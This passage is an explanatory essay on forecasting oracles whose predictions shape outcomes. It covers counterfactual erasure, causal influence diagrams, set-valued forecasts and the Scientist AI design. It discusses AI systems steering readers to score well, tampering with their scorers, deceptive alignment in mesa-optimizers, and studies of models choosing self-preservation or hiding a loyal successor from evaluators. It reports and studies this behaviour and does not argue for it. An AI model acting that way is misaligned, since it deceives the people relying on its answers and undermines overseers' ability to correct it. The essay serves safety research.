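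The hurricane case also shows that scoring an oracle on accuracy can penalize useful warnings. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. Suppose an oracle announces an 80% chance of an outbreak and the response cuts the chance to 20%. Its expected squared error is 0.52, compared with 0.25 if it always announced 50%. A system that learned from such scores could become less likely to give warnings that people act on.

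Markets and elections are more open to influence because the event consists of people's decisions. Investors who trust an oracle buy when it predicts that share prices will rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. A published election forecast can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog, as Simon discussed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suspect that every significant prediction about society has some effect of this kind, but stress that its strength depends on the forecaster's reach. A traffic service with millions of users can fill a road by calling it clear, while the same forecast from a small competitor would hardly change the traffic.

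An oracle that advises one person doesn't need such reach to affect the outcome, because that person may control it. Suppose the hospital director will cancel the Friday sessions if the oracle gives them less than an even chance of lasting until June, and that they otherwise have a 90% chance. A forecast of 0.9 is accurate and has an expected loss of 0.09. If the oracle announces 0, the director cancels the sessions, so that forecast is also accurate and its loss is zero. The oracle can therefore get a perfect score by ending sessions that would probably have lasted until June.

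Rubi and Johannes argue that self-consistent forecasts should tend to describe futures that look acceptable to the people reading them. If a forecast shows people that their own plan will end badly, they will usually change the plan, and the forecast won't come true. But readers may not see that their reaction causes the harm, and sometimes each person does best by reacting as everyone else does. An investor who expects a crash has good reason to sell, even though everyone would be better off if nobody sold. The director who cancels the Friday sessions has no such conflict of interest, but never finds out that the sessions would probably have lasted.

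## Can the reward for steering through answers be designed away?

The hospital's oracle could get a perfect score by forecasting that the Friday sessions would fail, because the director read the forecast and canceled the sessions before the developers scored it. One group of designs scores only forecasts that nobody has read. Another lets people read every forecast but prevents the oracle from choosing among self-fulfilling ones.

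### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O’Rourke occasionally has an answer thrown away unread. The director asks about something measurable, such as whether the Friday sessions will still be running in June, and the oracle produces an answer *o*. A random device then selects one of two procedures:

- Usually, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the director read the answer.
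- With a small probability ε, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until June and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O’Rourke call this an erasure.

If *F* is the outcome and *S* is the score, then

expected reward = ε × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0

The second term is zero whatever the oracle answers. In the first term, nobody has read *o*, so *o* can't affect *F*. The event's true probability is therefore fixed, as the theory of proper scoring rules assumes, and the oracle's best answer is its honest estimate of how likely the event is given that nobody reads the forecast.

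Suppose the sessions have a 30% chance of surviving when the anesthetists see no forecast. If they do see one, the chance is 0.2 + 0.5*p*, as before. The expected squared errors are:

| Forecast | Expected loss if people read it | Expected loss if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An ordinary oracle still scores best by announcing 0, but the counterfactual oracle scores best by announcing 0.3.

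Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed a dangerous oracle, for which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it and release would bring the highest possible reward. The counterfactual design removes that reward because the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads the answer. This works only if the oracle maximizes its reward on the current question alone and can't tamper with the automatic scorer.

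### Why the random choice comes last

Rubi and Johannes pointed out that old records can't distinguish a truthful predictor from one that maximizes its score. Randomly erasing answers can, because the oracle has to answer before anyone knows whether people will read what it said. If it announces 0 to discourage the anesthetists, its answer is also 0 when the answer is erased and scored, and 0 then scores worse than 0.3.

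Christiano proposed a similar scheme called counterfactual oversight. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes how people label a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has acted, and continuously train the system on them. Dai (2019) pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the counterfactual oracle is essentially the same thing. It is ordinary training on labeled examples, except that the training never stops and the examples are chosen at random. Replying to a question from Christiano, Armstrong (2019) explained in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the oracle doesn't need a reward. A program that predicts the next item in a sequence can work the same way.

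However, this protection works only over many answers. If the erasure rate is 1%, people will on average read 99 steering answers before the developers score one. That may be acceptable if each answer does only a little harm, but not if a single answer could do a lot.

### What erasure costs

A low erasure rate also means little training data. At 1%, a hospital that asks one question a week gets a scored answer about once every two years. At 20%, it gets about ten a year but loses a fifth of its answers. Developers can first train the oracle on old records and use erasures only to keep it up to date. Armstrong and O'Rourke also let many questions share one erasure, with the scores added together, so the hospital could ask for fifty forecasts at once.

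Somebody also has to find out the correct answer after an erasure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs. The director can therefore ask how long waits will be in June, but can't usefully ask whether a reorganization would work unless the hospital is prepared to carry it out without having seen the answer. As with delayed ratings, the director also can't get explanations this way.

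Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle will be wrong about the world in which people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, using only forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. When people did read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after the oracle announced 6. To be right, the oracle would have had to announce 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts, but not on the ones people read.

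### The same argument as a diagram

*Causal influence diagrams* make it easier to check where the incentive comes from. They use squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards, round shapes for everything else, and arrows for causes. According to a theorem in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a system can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. The system can influence it through an answer only if a chain of arrows also leads from the answer to that thing.

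In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the developers check the answer against events. The oracle therefore has an incentive to influence the world and can do so through its answer.

The counterfactual oracle never has an arrow from its answer to the world and an arrow from the world to its reward at the same time. The reward is always zero when people read the answer, so nothing in the world affects it, and when the scorer checks the answer instead, the answer has no effect on the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows both cases in one diagram with two worlds. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward depends only on the counterfactual one.

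The conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. If a technician can read erased answers in a log file and mentions one to the anesthetists, the real system has a causal link that the diagram lacks. The theorem also assumes a perfectly rational system that reasons about what its answer *causes*. A system might instead treat its answer as evidence of what similar systems will answer elsewhere, and the diagram doesn't cover that kind of reasoning.

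### Erasing the answer only in the system's model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that doesn't need to throw away real answers. It uses two models. The first, learned from observation, represents the real world, where people read the oracle's answers. The second is a planning model that the designers build by editing the first so that the oracle's screen is always blank. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict events in the blank-screen world, then displays it in the real one.

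This removes the same incentive as real erasure, because no answer can change anything in the planning model. The hospital can still read every answer. But the system must predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests using cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current one as a blank screen would. That seems reasonable for the Friday sessions, but nobody ever checks the resulting 30% against a real unread forecast. Actually erasing some answers would allow that check, but the hospital couldn't read those answers.

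*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes an intermediate approach for predictive models. People set up a random number generator and agree to ignore the model's output if one specific, unlikely number comes up. They then ask the model what will happen given that this number has come up. A deceptive system can't manipulate a truly random number, so they are asking about a world that could really occur and in which nobody uses the prediction.

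### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objects that anyone who has read a counterfactual answer is no longer in the world it describes. The director learns that the sessions have a 30% chance if nobody sees the forecast, but the director has now seen it. If the anesthetists see it too, the chance is 35%.

For many questions this error is small because people react weakly to the answer, and for tomorrow's rain it is nearly zero. Warnings may even work better when they come from a counterfactual oracle. As Holtman notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because people act on them. An ordinary oracle could learn to stop warning of outbreaks that people then prevent. In the earlier outbreak example, a counterfactual oracle has an incentive to keep announcing 80%, because the developers score it only when no warning went out.

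The objection is stronger when people react strongly to the answers or keep asking. Heitzig's founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing. If she keeps asking after everyone has read the latest figure, the truthful answers fall toward 10%, just as they did under retraining. Nothing rewards the oracle for this decline, but it hurts her chances as much as a hostile forecaster might have.

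The counterfactual oracle's answer also depends on what people do when they see no forecast. If the director who cancels sessions after an unfavorable forecast carries on when there is none, the oracle gives the sessions' true 90% chance and they go ahead. If the director instead cancels unless there is a favorable forecast, the oracle gives 0 and the director cancels. The hospital has to choose this default with some care, since it can determine whether the sessions happen.

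### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig wants an answer that is still true after people have read it, without letting the oracle choose among several such answers. The proposed oracle reports a set of probabilities. The resulting probability must lie in the set, whatever part of the set a reader believes. The set must also be the smallest one this rule allows, so the oracle has nothing to choose.

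A program can build the set from nothing. It first asks how likely the event is if the oracle gives no answer, and puts that probability in the set. It then asks what would happen if people believed any part of the set so far, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. For the Friday sessions, if the set has to be an unbroken range and the program rounds outward to two decimal places, the steps are:

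| What people believe | Highest resulting probability | Range so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| Any part of 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| Any part of 0.30 to 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Any part of 0.30 to 0.39 | 0.395 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Any part of 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

The last step adds nothing, so the oracle reports "between 30% and 40%". This is the smallest acceptable range. Any acceptable range must contain 0.30, because a reader may ignore the answer. It must then contain 0.35, because a reader may believe 0.30, and so on through the table. Mathematicians call the result the least fixed point. Heitzig proves that it exists for any reaction, even one with sudden jumps.

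The simple result, a range from the no-answer probability to the self-consistent forecast, requires two assumptions. The first is that announcing a higher probability never lowers the actual one, and that the actual one changes without jumps as the announced one changes. The linear example satisfies both conditions. The second assumption is that announcing a range never produces a probability outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. This could fail if the anesthetists read "between 30% and 40%", decided that the oracle had no idea and refused to volunteer.

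The bottom of the range, from 30% to 35%, matters only for people who ignore the oracle, because anyone who believes some part of the range makes the true chance at least 35%. A set containing only 40% would be more precise and still self-consistent for everyone who believed it. But an oracle that reports single self-consistent forecasts needs a way to choose when there are several, and starting from the no-answer probability avoids that choice.

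For the director who cancels unpromising sessions, the same procedure gives a single number. Without a forecast, the sessions go ahead and have a 90% chance of success, and that chance doesn't change if the director believes a forecast of 0.9. The oracle therefore has to report exactly 0.9 and can't get a perfect score by announcing 0.

### What the range leaves out

Heitzig's oracle sometimes gives a range when a decision requires a single figure. For example, the outbreak's probability might be 80% with no warning and fall steadily as the warning gets stronger, reaching 20% after a warning of 80%. If people respond to the middle of a range, the oracle's rule then gives a range from 20% to 80%. That range is accurate, but the counterfactual oracle's single figure of 80% is a better reason to order vaccines.

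Heitzig assumes that wide ranges unsettle the founder, which breaks the second assumption. If the set can have gaps, the smallest one then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few scattered values up to 0.40. The process starts at 0.4 and drifts downward, so the set omits 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true if announced. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast gives 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information. People have to choose between the two rules in advance, but then the oracle can't switch between them to get a result.

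The rule also needs an honest estimate of how people would react to each possible report. Heitzig would have a network make these estimates and a separate program build the set. The developers can score the network only on the report they release, so they can't test its estimates for the others. They also have to prevent the network from learning to shift its estimates so that the program arrives at a convenient set. Heitzig would do this by keeping any training signal from passing back through the choice of set, an application of consequence-invariant training.

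LawZero takes a similar approach. In *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), developers ask the predictor what the probability would be if it answered *q*, for several values of *q*, rather than what would happen if nobody read the answer. For the Friday sessions, the replies would be 0.2 for *q* = 0, 0.35 for *q* = 0.3 and 0.7 for *q* = 1. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open problem.

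Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between self-consistent answers to code outside the predictor. That code may, for example, choose the answer with the lower predicted harm. In the bank example, it would announce a 10% chance of a run instead of 90%. The code still chooses by outcome, but it chooses from two or three listed answers under a rule that people can read, which leaves much less room for a loophole than a hidden choice inside the network. If no answer is self-consistent, the code can pick the one that comes closest to being so. Heitzig offers the set-valued rule as a neutral way to make this choice, but notes that the LawZero design releases a single output.

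### When several oracles answer

If an oracle's answer is erased, the hospital that asked for it will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle can predict that it will happen. The first oracle's best answer then describes a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast.

Suppose two oracles cover the Friday sessions, and the staff always consult one when the other is blank. Each oracle then has to predict how people will react to the other. Both end up announcing about 0.4, the self-consistent forecast, instead of the 0.3 the design was supposed to produce. With the founder's reactions, the pair could settle near either 0.1 or 0.9, so there are again several self-fulfilling answers, even though neither oracle gains by influencing its own result.

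One commenter on Dai's post noted that this could happen by accident if several groups each built an oracle to predict the stock market. The groups could avoid it by using one shared random number to decide when to erase all their oracles' answers. If two oracles' answers were instead erased independently, each 1% of the time, both would be erased on only about one question in 10,000. Competing investors have little reason to cooperate, and they may not know about one another's oracles. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several predictors to future work.

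### Truthful answers from a dangerous source

An oracle can also do harm by answering correctly. Suppose the director asks what next June's inspection report will say. If a hostile AI will control the file by then, the correct answer is whatever that AI writes in it. The AI might write instructions that benefit it, expecting an oracle to copy them months earlier. The oracle is rewarded for matching the file, so it prints the instructions, and people usually read them. Dai lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved, and adds that the hostile agent could also be an unfriendly government.

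Erasing the answer doesn't help, because the dangerous text doesn't depend on anyone having read the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends asking only about worlds without powerful AI systems, which would also deal with rival oracles. But this takes the answer even further from the reader's world. A forecast of hospital waits in a June without powerful AI could be badly wrong about a hospital that uses AI to schedule its operations. Asking for a number is safer than asking for text. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, goes further by allowing only answers from a short list.

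### The reward and the trained system

The arguments about erasure show which answers earn the most reward. They apply to a trained system only if training makes it behave as though it were maximizing that reward on the current question. Everitt and colleagues call the system's utility "a kind of fiction", because the system receives no rewards after training ends. They still expect this fiction to be a good predictor of behavior, particularly for more advanced systems.

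Alex Turner objected in the comments under Dai's post that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle might look for ways to interfere with it. Dai first replied that the risk seemed small if the machine only measured the distance between a stored answer and the correct one. Another commenter added that gradient descent, the usual method of training by small adjustments, wouldn't reward such interference.

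Dai then noticed that developers couldn't tell from the scores whether a system was trying to match the June record or to make the machine display a good score. Both kinds of system would give identical answers until one of them found a way to tamper with the machine. Even a system trying to match the record might change the record if it got the chance. Dai concluded that training would have to produce a system that ignores its influence on the record even when it has some, and thought such an agent would be rather unnatural.

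This worry is more serious for a system that already searches for ways to raise its score than for one that just fits data. Erasure gives neither system a reward for steering its readers. But a system that had acquired some other goal could answer truthfully for years, then use a single answer to pursue that goal. With an erasure rate of 1%, there would be a 99% chance that people would read that answer.

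## Can a system trained only to predict acquire goals?

An oracle could acquire a goal of its own even if developers rewarded only accurate prediction. A network that learns to predict human writing has to predict people who want things, and may reproduce their schemes. A system that answers hard questions has to choose what to compute, which already resembles pursuing a goal. Training might also select a network that runs its own search, optimizing for something other than accuracy.

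### Imitating people who have goals

During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text by assigning a probability to each possible token. Researchers call the result a base model. To generate text with it, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

People pursuing goals wrote much of the training text, so the model has to infer those goals to predict it. Suppose a hospital director types the heading "How our manager got the recorded wait below six weeks" and has a base model write the rest. The memo may well describe removing patients from the waiting list if they miss a phone call. If the director adds that the hospital has banned this, the next memo may describe removing patients who don't answer a letter, because a manager under pressure would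 have tried that next. The model would then have produced a nearest unblocked strategy just by estimating what such a manager would write.

The best reply is that simulating an agent differs from being one. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents do from making predictions to influence events. A crime writer can work out how a poisoner would escape detection without wanting anybody dead. The same base model would write a patient's complaint just as readily under a different heading, so the manager's goal lasts only as long as the prompt supports it. This is good evidence that the model has no lasting plot, but patients can still be harmed if the director carries out the memo. Imitation leads to loophole-seeking when the prompt makes a loophole-seeking author likely, the model imitates that author well and somebody acts on the text.

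Sampling from a predictor is still safer than maximizing, as long as the request is modest. In this invented example, the second column shows how often managers would propose each scheme. The last two columns show how often each would appear in memos about managers who met the target:

| Scheme | Share of all proposals | Chance of a wait below ten weeks | Chance of a wait below six weeks | Share of memos, ten-week target | Share of memos, six-week target |
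|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike off after one missed call | 2% | 97% | 80% | 7% | 48% |
| Strike off after one unanswered letter | 3% | 95% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Open the theaters on Fridays | 25% | 70% | 1% | 62% | 7% |
| Text reminders | 40% | 10% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| App reminders | 30% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A system that maximized the chance of success would choose the phone call scheme for either target. With the ten-week target, the predictor usually describes opening the theaters, because managers propose that far more often. With the six-week target, 93% of its memos describe striking patients off.

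### Which prompts stay safe

*Conditioning Predictive Models* applies similar reasoning to who wrote the text. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine by 2022. As AI systems improve, a model prompted for impressive work becomes more likely to predict an AI's writing instead of a person's. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 continued an article headed "The future of AI", it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". OpenAI had already trained that model to follow instructions, so the attribution may not have come from prediction alone.

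As with the hospital's inspection report, the predicted author could be a hostile AI. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and assumes it could fake any text people might ask for. If people would produce the requested result one time in 100, they are still about 100 times more likely than the AI to be its source. If people would produce it one time in a million, the AI is about 100 times more likely. Even a predictor that isn't superintelligent could mislead people with an imperfect prediction of what such an AI would write.

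A prompt can describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, which makes it less likely that anyone builds a hostile AI later, but it can't rule out one that already exists. Training only on old text also makes a hostile AI less likely, but leaves the predictor with less data. Feeding one answer into the next prompt raises the risk, because a year's research that appears overnight is less plausible than research that takes a year. Separate, modest questions are safer, but if each has an independent probability *p* of drawing on a hostile author, one will do so after about 1/*p* questions on average.

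The paper's fallback is to ask only for what people could plausibly have produced. This rule is reasonable for a memo about waiting times, but it excludes the superhuman answers that people might most want from an oracle.

### What the training text contributes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much a model's choices depend on the text about AI in its pretraining data. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data differed only in that text. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the misaligned action was to build a successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators.

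The researchers had written training documents about situations similar to those in some of the questions. They held out the other questions to see whether the effects would carry over.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
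| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't indicate a drive to misbehave. The fall to 9% is more informative, because the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text and nobody had rewarded the model for any choice. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs had a smaller effect, which didn't carry over to the separate questions.

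All four models then received the same further training on example conversations and preferred answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained earlier on text about well-behaved AIs. Even the model trained earlier on more text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one.

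The experiment shows that a model can learn from prediction alone which choices an AI character is likely to make, but a single choice between two written options doesn't show that the model would pursue a goal over time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a related finding that training models on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) leads them to reward hack.

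### Choosing what to compute

Yudkowsky's objection applies even to an oracle that has never read anything about people. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the early essay that Grace quoted, he wrote that an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Even an answer that seems to involve no goal, such as glancing at a watch and saying "7:30", depends on a lot of background optimization, including a brain that evolution shaped and a watch that somebody designed and bought.

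A superintelligent oracle would have to plan what to learn, choose efficient methods and improve its own code. Yudkowsky allowed that people could quibble about the word "goal", but insisted that such an oracle had to contain a very powerful optimization process. In one failure he imagined, the oracle fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get quick answers.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts much of this. A predictor of tomorrow's posts on a web forum can't model the whole world, so it has to concentrate on the parts that matter. The hospital's oracle might likewise have to choose between examining the flu season and the staff rota. If someone blocks one calculation, it may find a similar one, but neither calculation removes patients from a list. The oracle would seek loopholes in the world only if its search also covered actions outside the calculation, such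 as acquiring computers or making the hospital more predictable. Karnofsky's answer to Tallinn, that the program can calculate with what it has, applies here.

That answer depends on the system using only its own calculations to make predictions, not the rest of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a predictor might start treating the whole world as a resource for making predictions, and that tests of its behavior might not reveal this in advance. A predictor might also solve a problem by searching through possible programs and running one that has a harmful goal. Unlike an agent with good values, it wouldn't try to avoid this, because it has no preference about the result.

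The paper suggests having the model audit such searches or limiting how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. Yudkowsky argues convincingly that a capable oracle needs internal optimization, but his argument gives much less reason to expect that optimization to extend to the hospital.

### A search that training selects

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues analyzed how training could select a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

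Testing against the hospital's old records may not expose such a network, just as it couldn't expose a score maximizer. Suppose the network has the goal of short recorded waits, has inferred that it is in training, and predicts accurately so that training won't change its goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Once the hospital relies on the network, the network could choose forecasts that lead the director to remove patients from the waiting list.

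This requires a goal about future states of the world, an understanding of training and a reason to wait. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Hubinger led, argues that all of these are less likely when the objective is prediction:

- Any network that predicts well already contains a detailed model of the world, and the instruction to predict the next token adds little to it. "Satisfy human preferences" is much harder to specify, so training for that might more easily settle on a simpler goal combined with deception.
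- Pretraining scores each prediction separately and doesn't directly reward concern for the future.
- Knowing that it is a model in training helps a network only slightly with predicting text, although a very capable one would probably learn this eventually.

The simplicity argument is informal, and the paper acknowledges a gap in it. A predictor also needs some idea of which data it is predicting, such as web pages collected by a particular procedure. That may be harder to specify than a deceptive goal, because a deceptive network can work out during training which predictions will serve its goal. Bengio and colleagues try to make the case for predictors more rigorous with a mathematical bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor.

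Later training may be a bigger risk. A base model needs to represent long-term planning because it predicts people who plan. If developers then reward it for being helpful, it may at first predict what a helpful person would write. Further training could remove the rest of the simulated person and use the planning ability to choose the model's own outputs. To reduce this risk, *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests mixing in more prediction training or penalizing changes from the base model. It describes it as plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human ratings remains a predictor.

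### Planning inside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, have found simple planning in models trained only to predict. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and shapes the words that lead up to it.

The researchers' clearest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models they tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an". When the researchers suppressed the internal features for the planned word, the models became less likely to choose "an". Base models were slightly better at this task than instruction-trained versions, which were better at choosing between "is" and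 "are".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied how 23 models, including base and instruction-trained versions, write rhyming couplets. They altered the models' internal activity at the end of the first line so that it represented a different rhyme. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers found signs of planning in models with as few as one billion parameters, and stronger signs after instruction training.

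Evidence for longer plans is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen found that even their larger models seldom shaped a line to lead up to its rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme was detectable at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that point. The other models continued to depend on the earlier word they had to rhyme with. A network can therefore contain information about a future word without using it to plan.

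*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on programming problems. The instruction-trained version solved 13 problems by planning ahead and 11 by improvising. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only seven of the 13 that involved planning. In one failure, it was planning toward two different formulas at once, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, it gave the correct answer. They concluded that instruction training improves planning but doesn't create it. The comparison exaggerates the instruction-trained version's advantage because the researchers had picked problems that version could solve.

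None of this planning requires a goal in the outside world. People who write "an accountant" already know the noun when they write "an", so a model that anticipates the noun is just predicting their writing well. It would be more worrying if a model chose its early words to make the rest of the text easier to predict. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and tasks that mostly involve planning a few words ahead, so they provide little evidence about long-term plans in the largest models.

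### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved during its later training. The tasks were about matters such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behavior. Another language model judged whether each response showed reasoning of this kind.

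| Stage of training | Responses showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that this training may have narrowed the model's behavior to the reasoning patterns that earned the reward. In these results, more reinforcement learning did not always make such behavior more common. Training on preferences, a form of approval training, raised the rate more than the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning did.

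The exact rates are uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200, but on 88% of the final model's responses. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned for longer, the cutoff may have removed more of their final answers.

Two other studies suggest that models can pursue goals without doing so relentlessly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models do not fully use their abilities toward a given goal. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) placed AI agents in realistic tasks where breaking a rule could help them succeed. Violations were rare overall, and making the shortcut more useful increased them more than raising the stakes did, as one would expect from loophole-seeking. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

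None of these studies follows one model on the same test from pure prediction to the end of reinforcement learning, so they don't show what share of goal-directed behavior comes from each stage. Training only to predict is enough to produce planning a few words ahead, and later training usually strengthens that planning. Prediction training is also enough to shape the choices of an AI character, as the 36-point difference between Tice and colleagues' models shows. In OLMo, the rate of self-preserving or deceptive reasoning was 25% after training on example answers. It rose 13 points with training on preferences and another eight with early reinforcement learning, then fell 34 points over the rest of reinforcement learning. The rate wasn't measured before the training on example answers, so we don't know how much of the 25% was already present in the base model.

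## How does the Scientist AI proposal try to keep a predictor free of goals?

A language model can learn goal-directed behavior from the people whose text it imitates, and rewards in later training can strengthen that behavior. The Scientist AI design tries to prevent both by changing the training data and the training signal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded LawZero in 2025 to build it.

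Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described the first version of Scientist AI, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). This version combined a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a system that uses those theories to answer questions. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues adds definitions, requirements and a theorem about one component, the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the ways a system can affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero aims to limit the first two while increasing the third.

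### From a document to a released answer

The first stage rewrites the source text. A hospital's annual review might say, "Our typical wait is now below ten weeks." An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, so it learns to write what hospital managers write. LawZero's dataset would instead record that the hospital's management made this claim in its 2026 review. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a "communication act" and the rewriting "contextualization". Only direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts.

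The record is true even if the claim is false. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and whose probability the predictor has to estimate. In an invented example, the evidence so far gives a 50% chance that the wait is below ten weeks. Managers would publish the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false, so by Bayes' rule their review raises the probability only to 54%. A patients' group then complains of long waits. It would do this 20% of the time if waits were short and 70% if they were long, so the probability falls to 25%.

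The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability that each statement is true given all the data. Whenever somebody claims X, the design requires "X is true" to be among the possible explanations for the claim. This gives the predictor practice in judging what is true in fields such as management, where nearly all the data are claims.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could still imitate people, because it would keep the information needed to predict the next word of a text. A user could ask how likely a desperate manager is to write a particular memo, for example. But the user would have to ask about the memo itself, because a question about waiting times calls for an estimate of those times. LawZero would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because existing language models have already learned by imitation, though Bengio and colleagues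 suggest adapting one as an experiment.

In the second stage, the predictor answers questions, either in one calculation or with help from a second model called the Explainer. If someone asks whether patients will really be waiting less than ten weeks by June, the Explainer might propose the statement "the hospital removes people from the list before counting them". Suppose the predictor gives this statement a 60% probability, and gives waits under ten weeks a 20% chance if it is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Its answer is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 40%. The Explainer only proposes statements, and the predictor supplies all the probabilities. Users can read the statements to see what the answer relies on.

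In the third stage, ordinary code releases or withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability. The code then queries the predictor for the probability of a listed harm if the user saw that figure, and the estimate is 30%. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the code withholds it.

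People have to write the list of harms, and they will leave gaps. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and is not a goal for the predictor. This is the most precise version of the case for non-agentic AI. Gaps in a rule do the most damage when something is searching for them, and a predictor without goals would not search for them, though the person asking it questions might.

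Small risks can also accumulate. If the code releases 1,000 answers that each raise the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiply, the odds rise about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could combine like this. Their safety argument assumes that the total risk would stay within a chosen limit if the predictor were perfectly honest, and somebody would have to establish that assumption for each deployment.

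### What consequence-invariant training forbids

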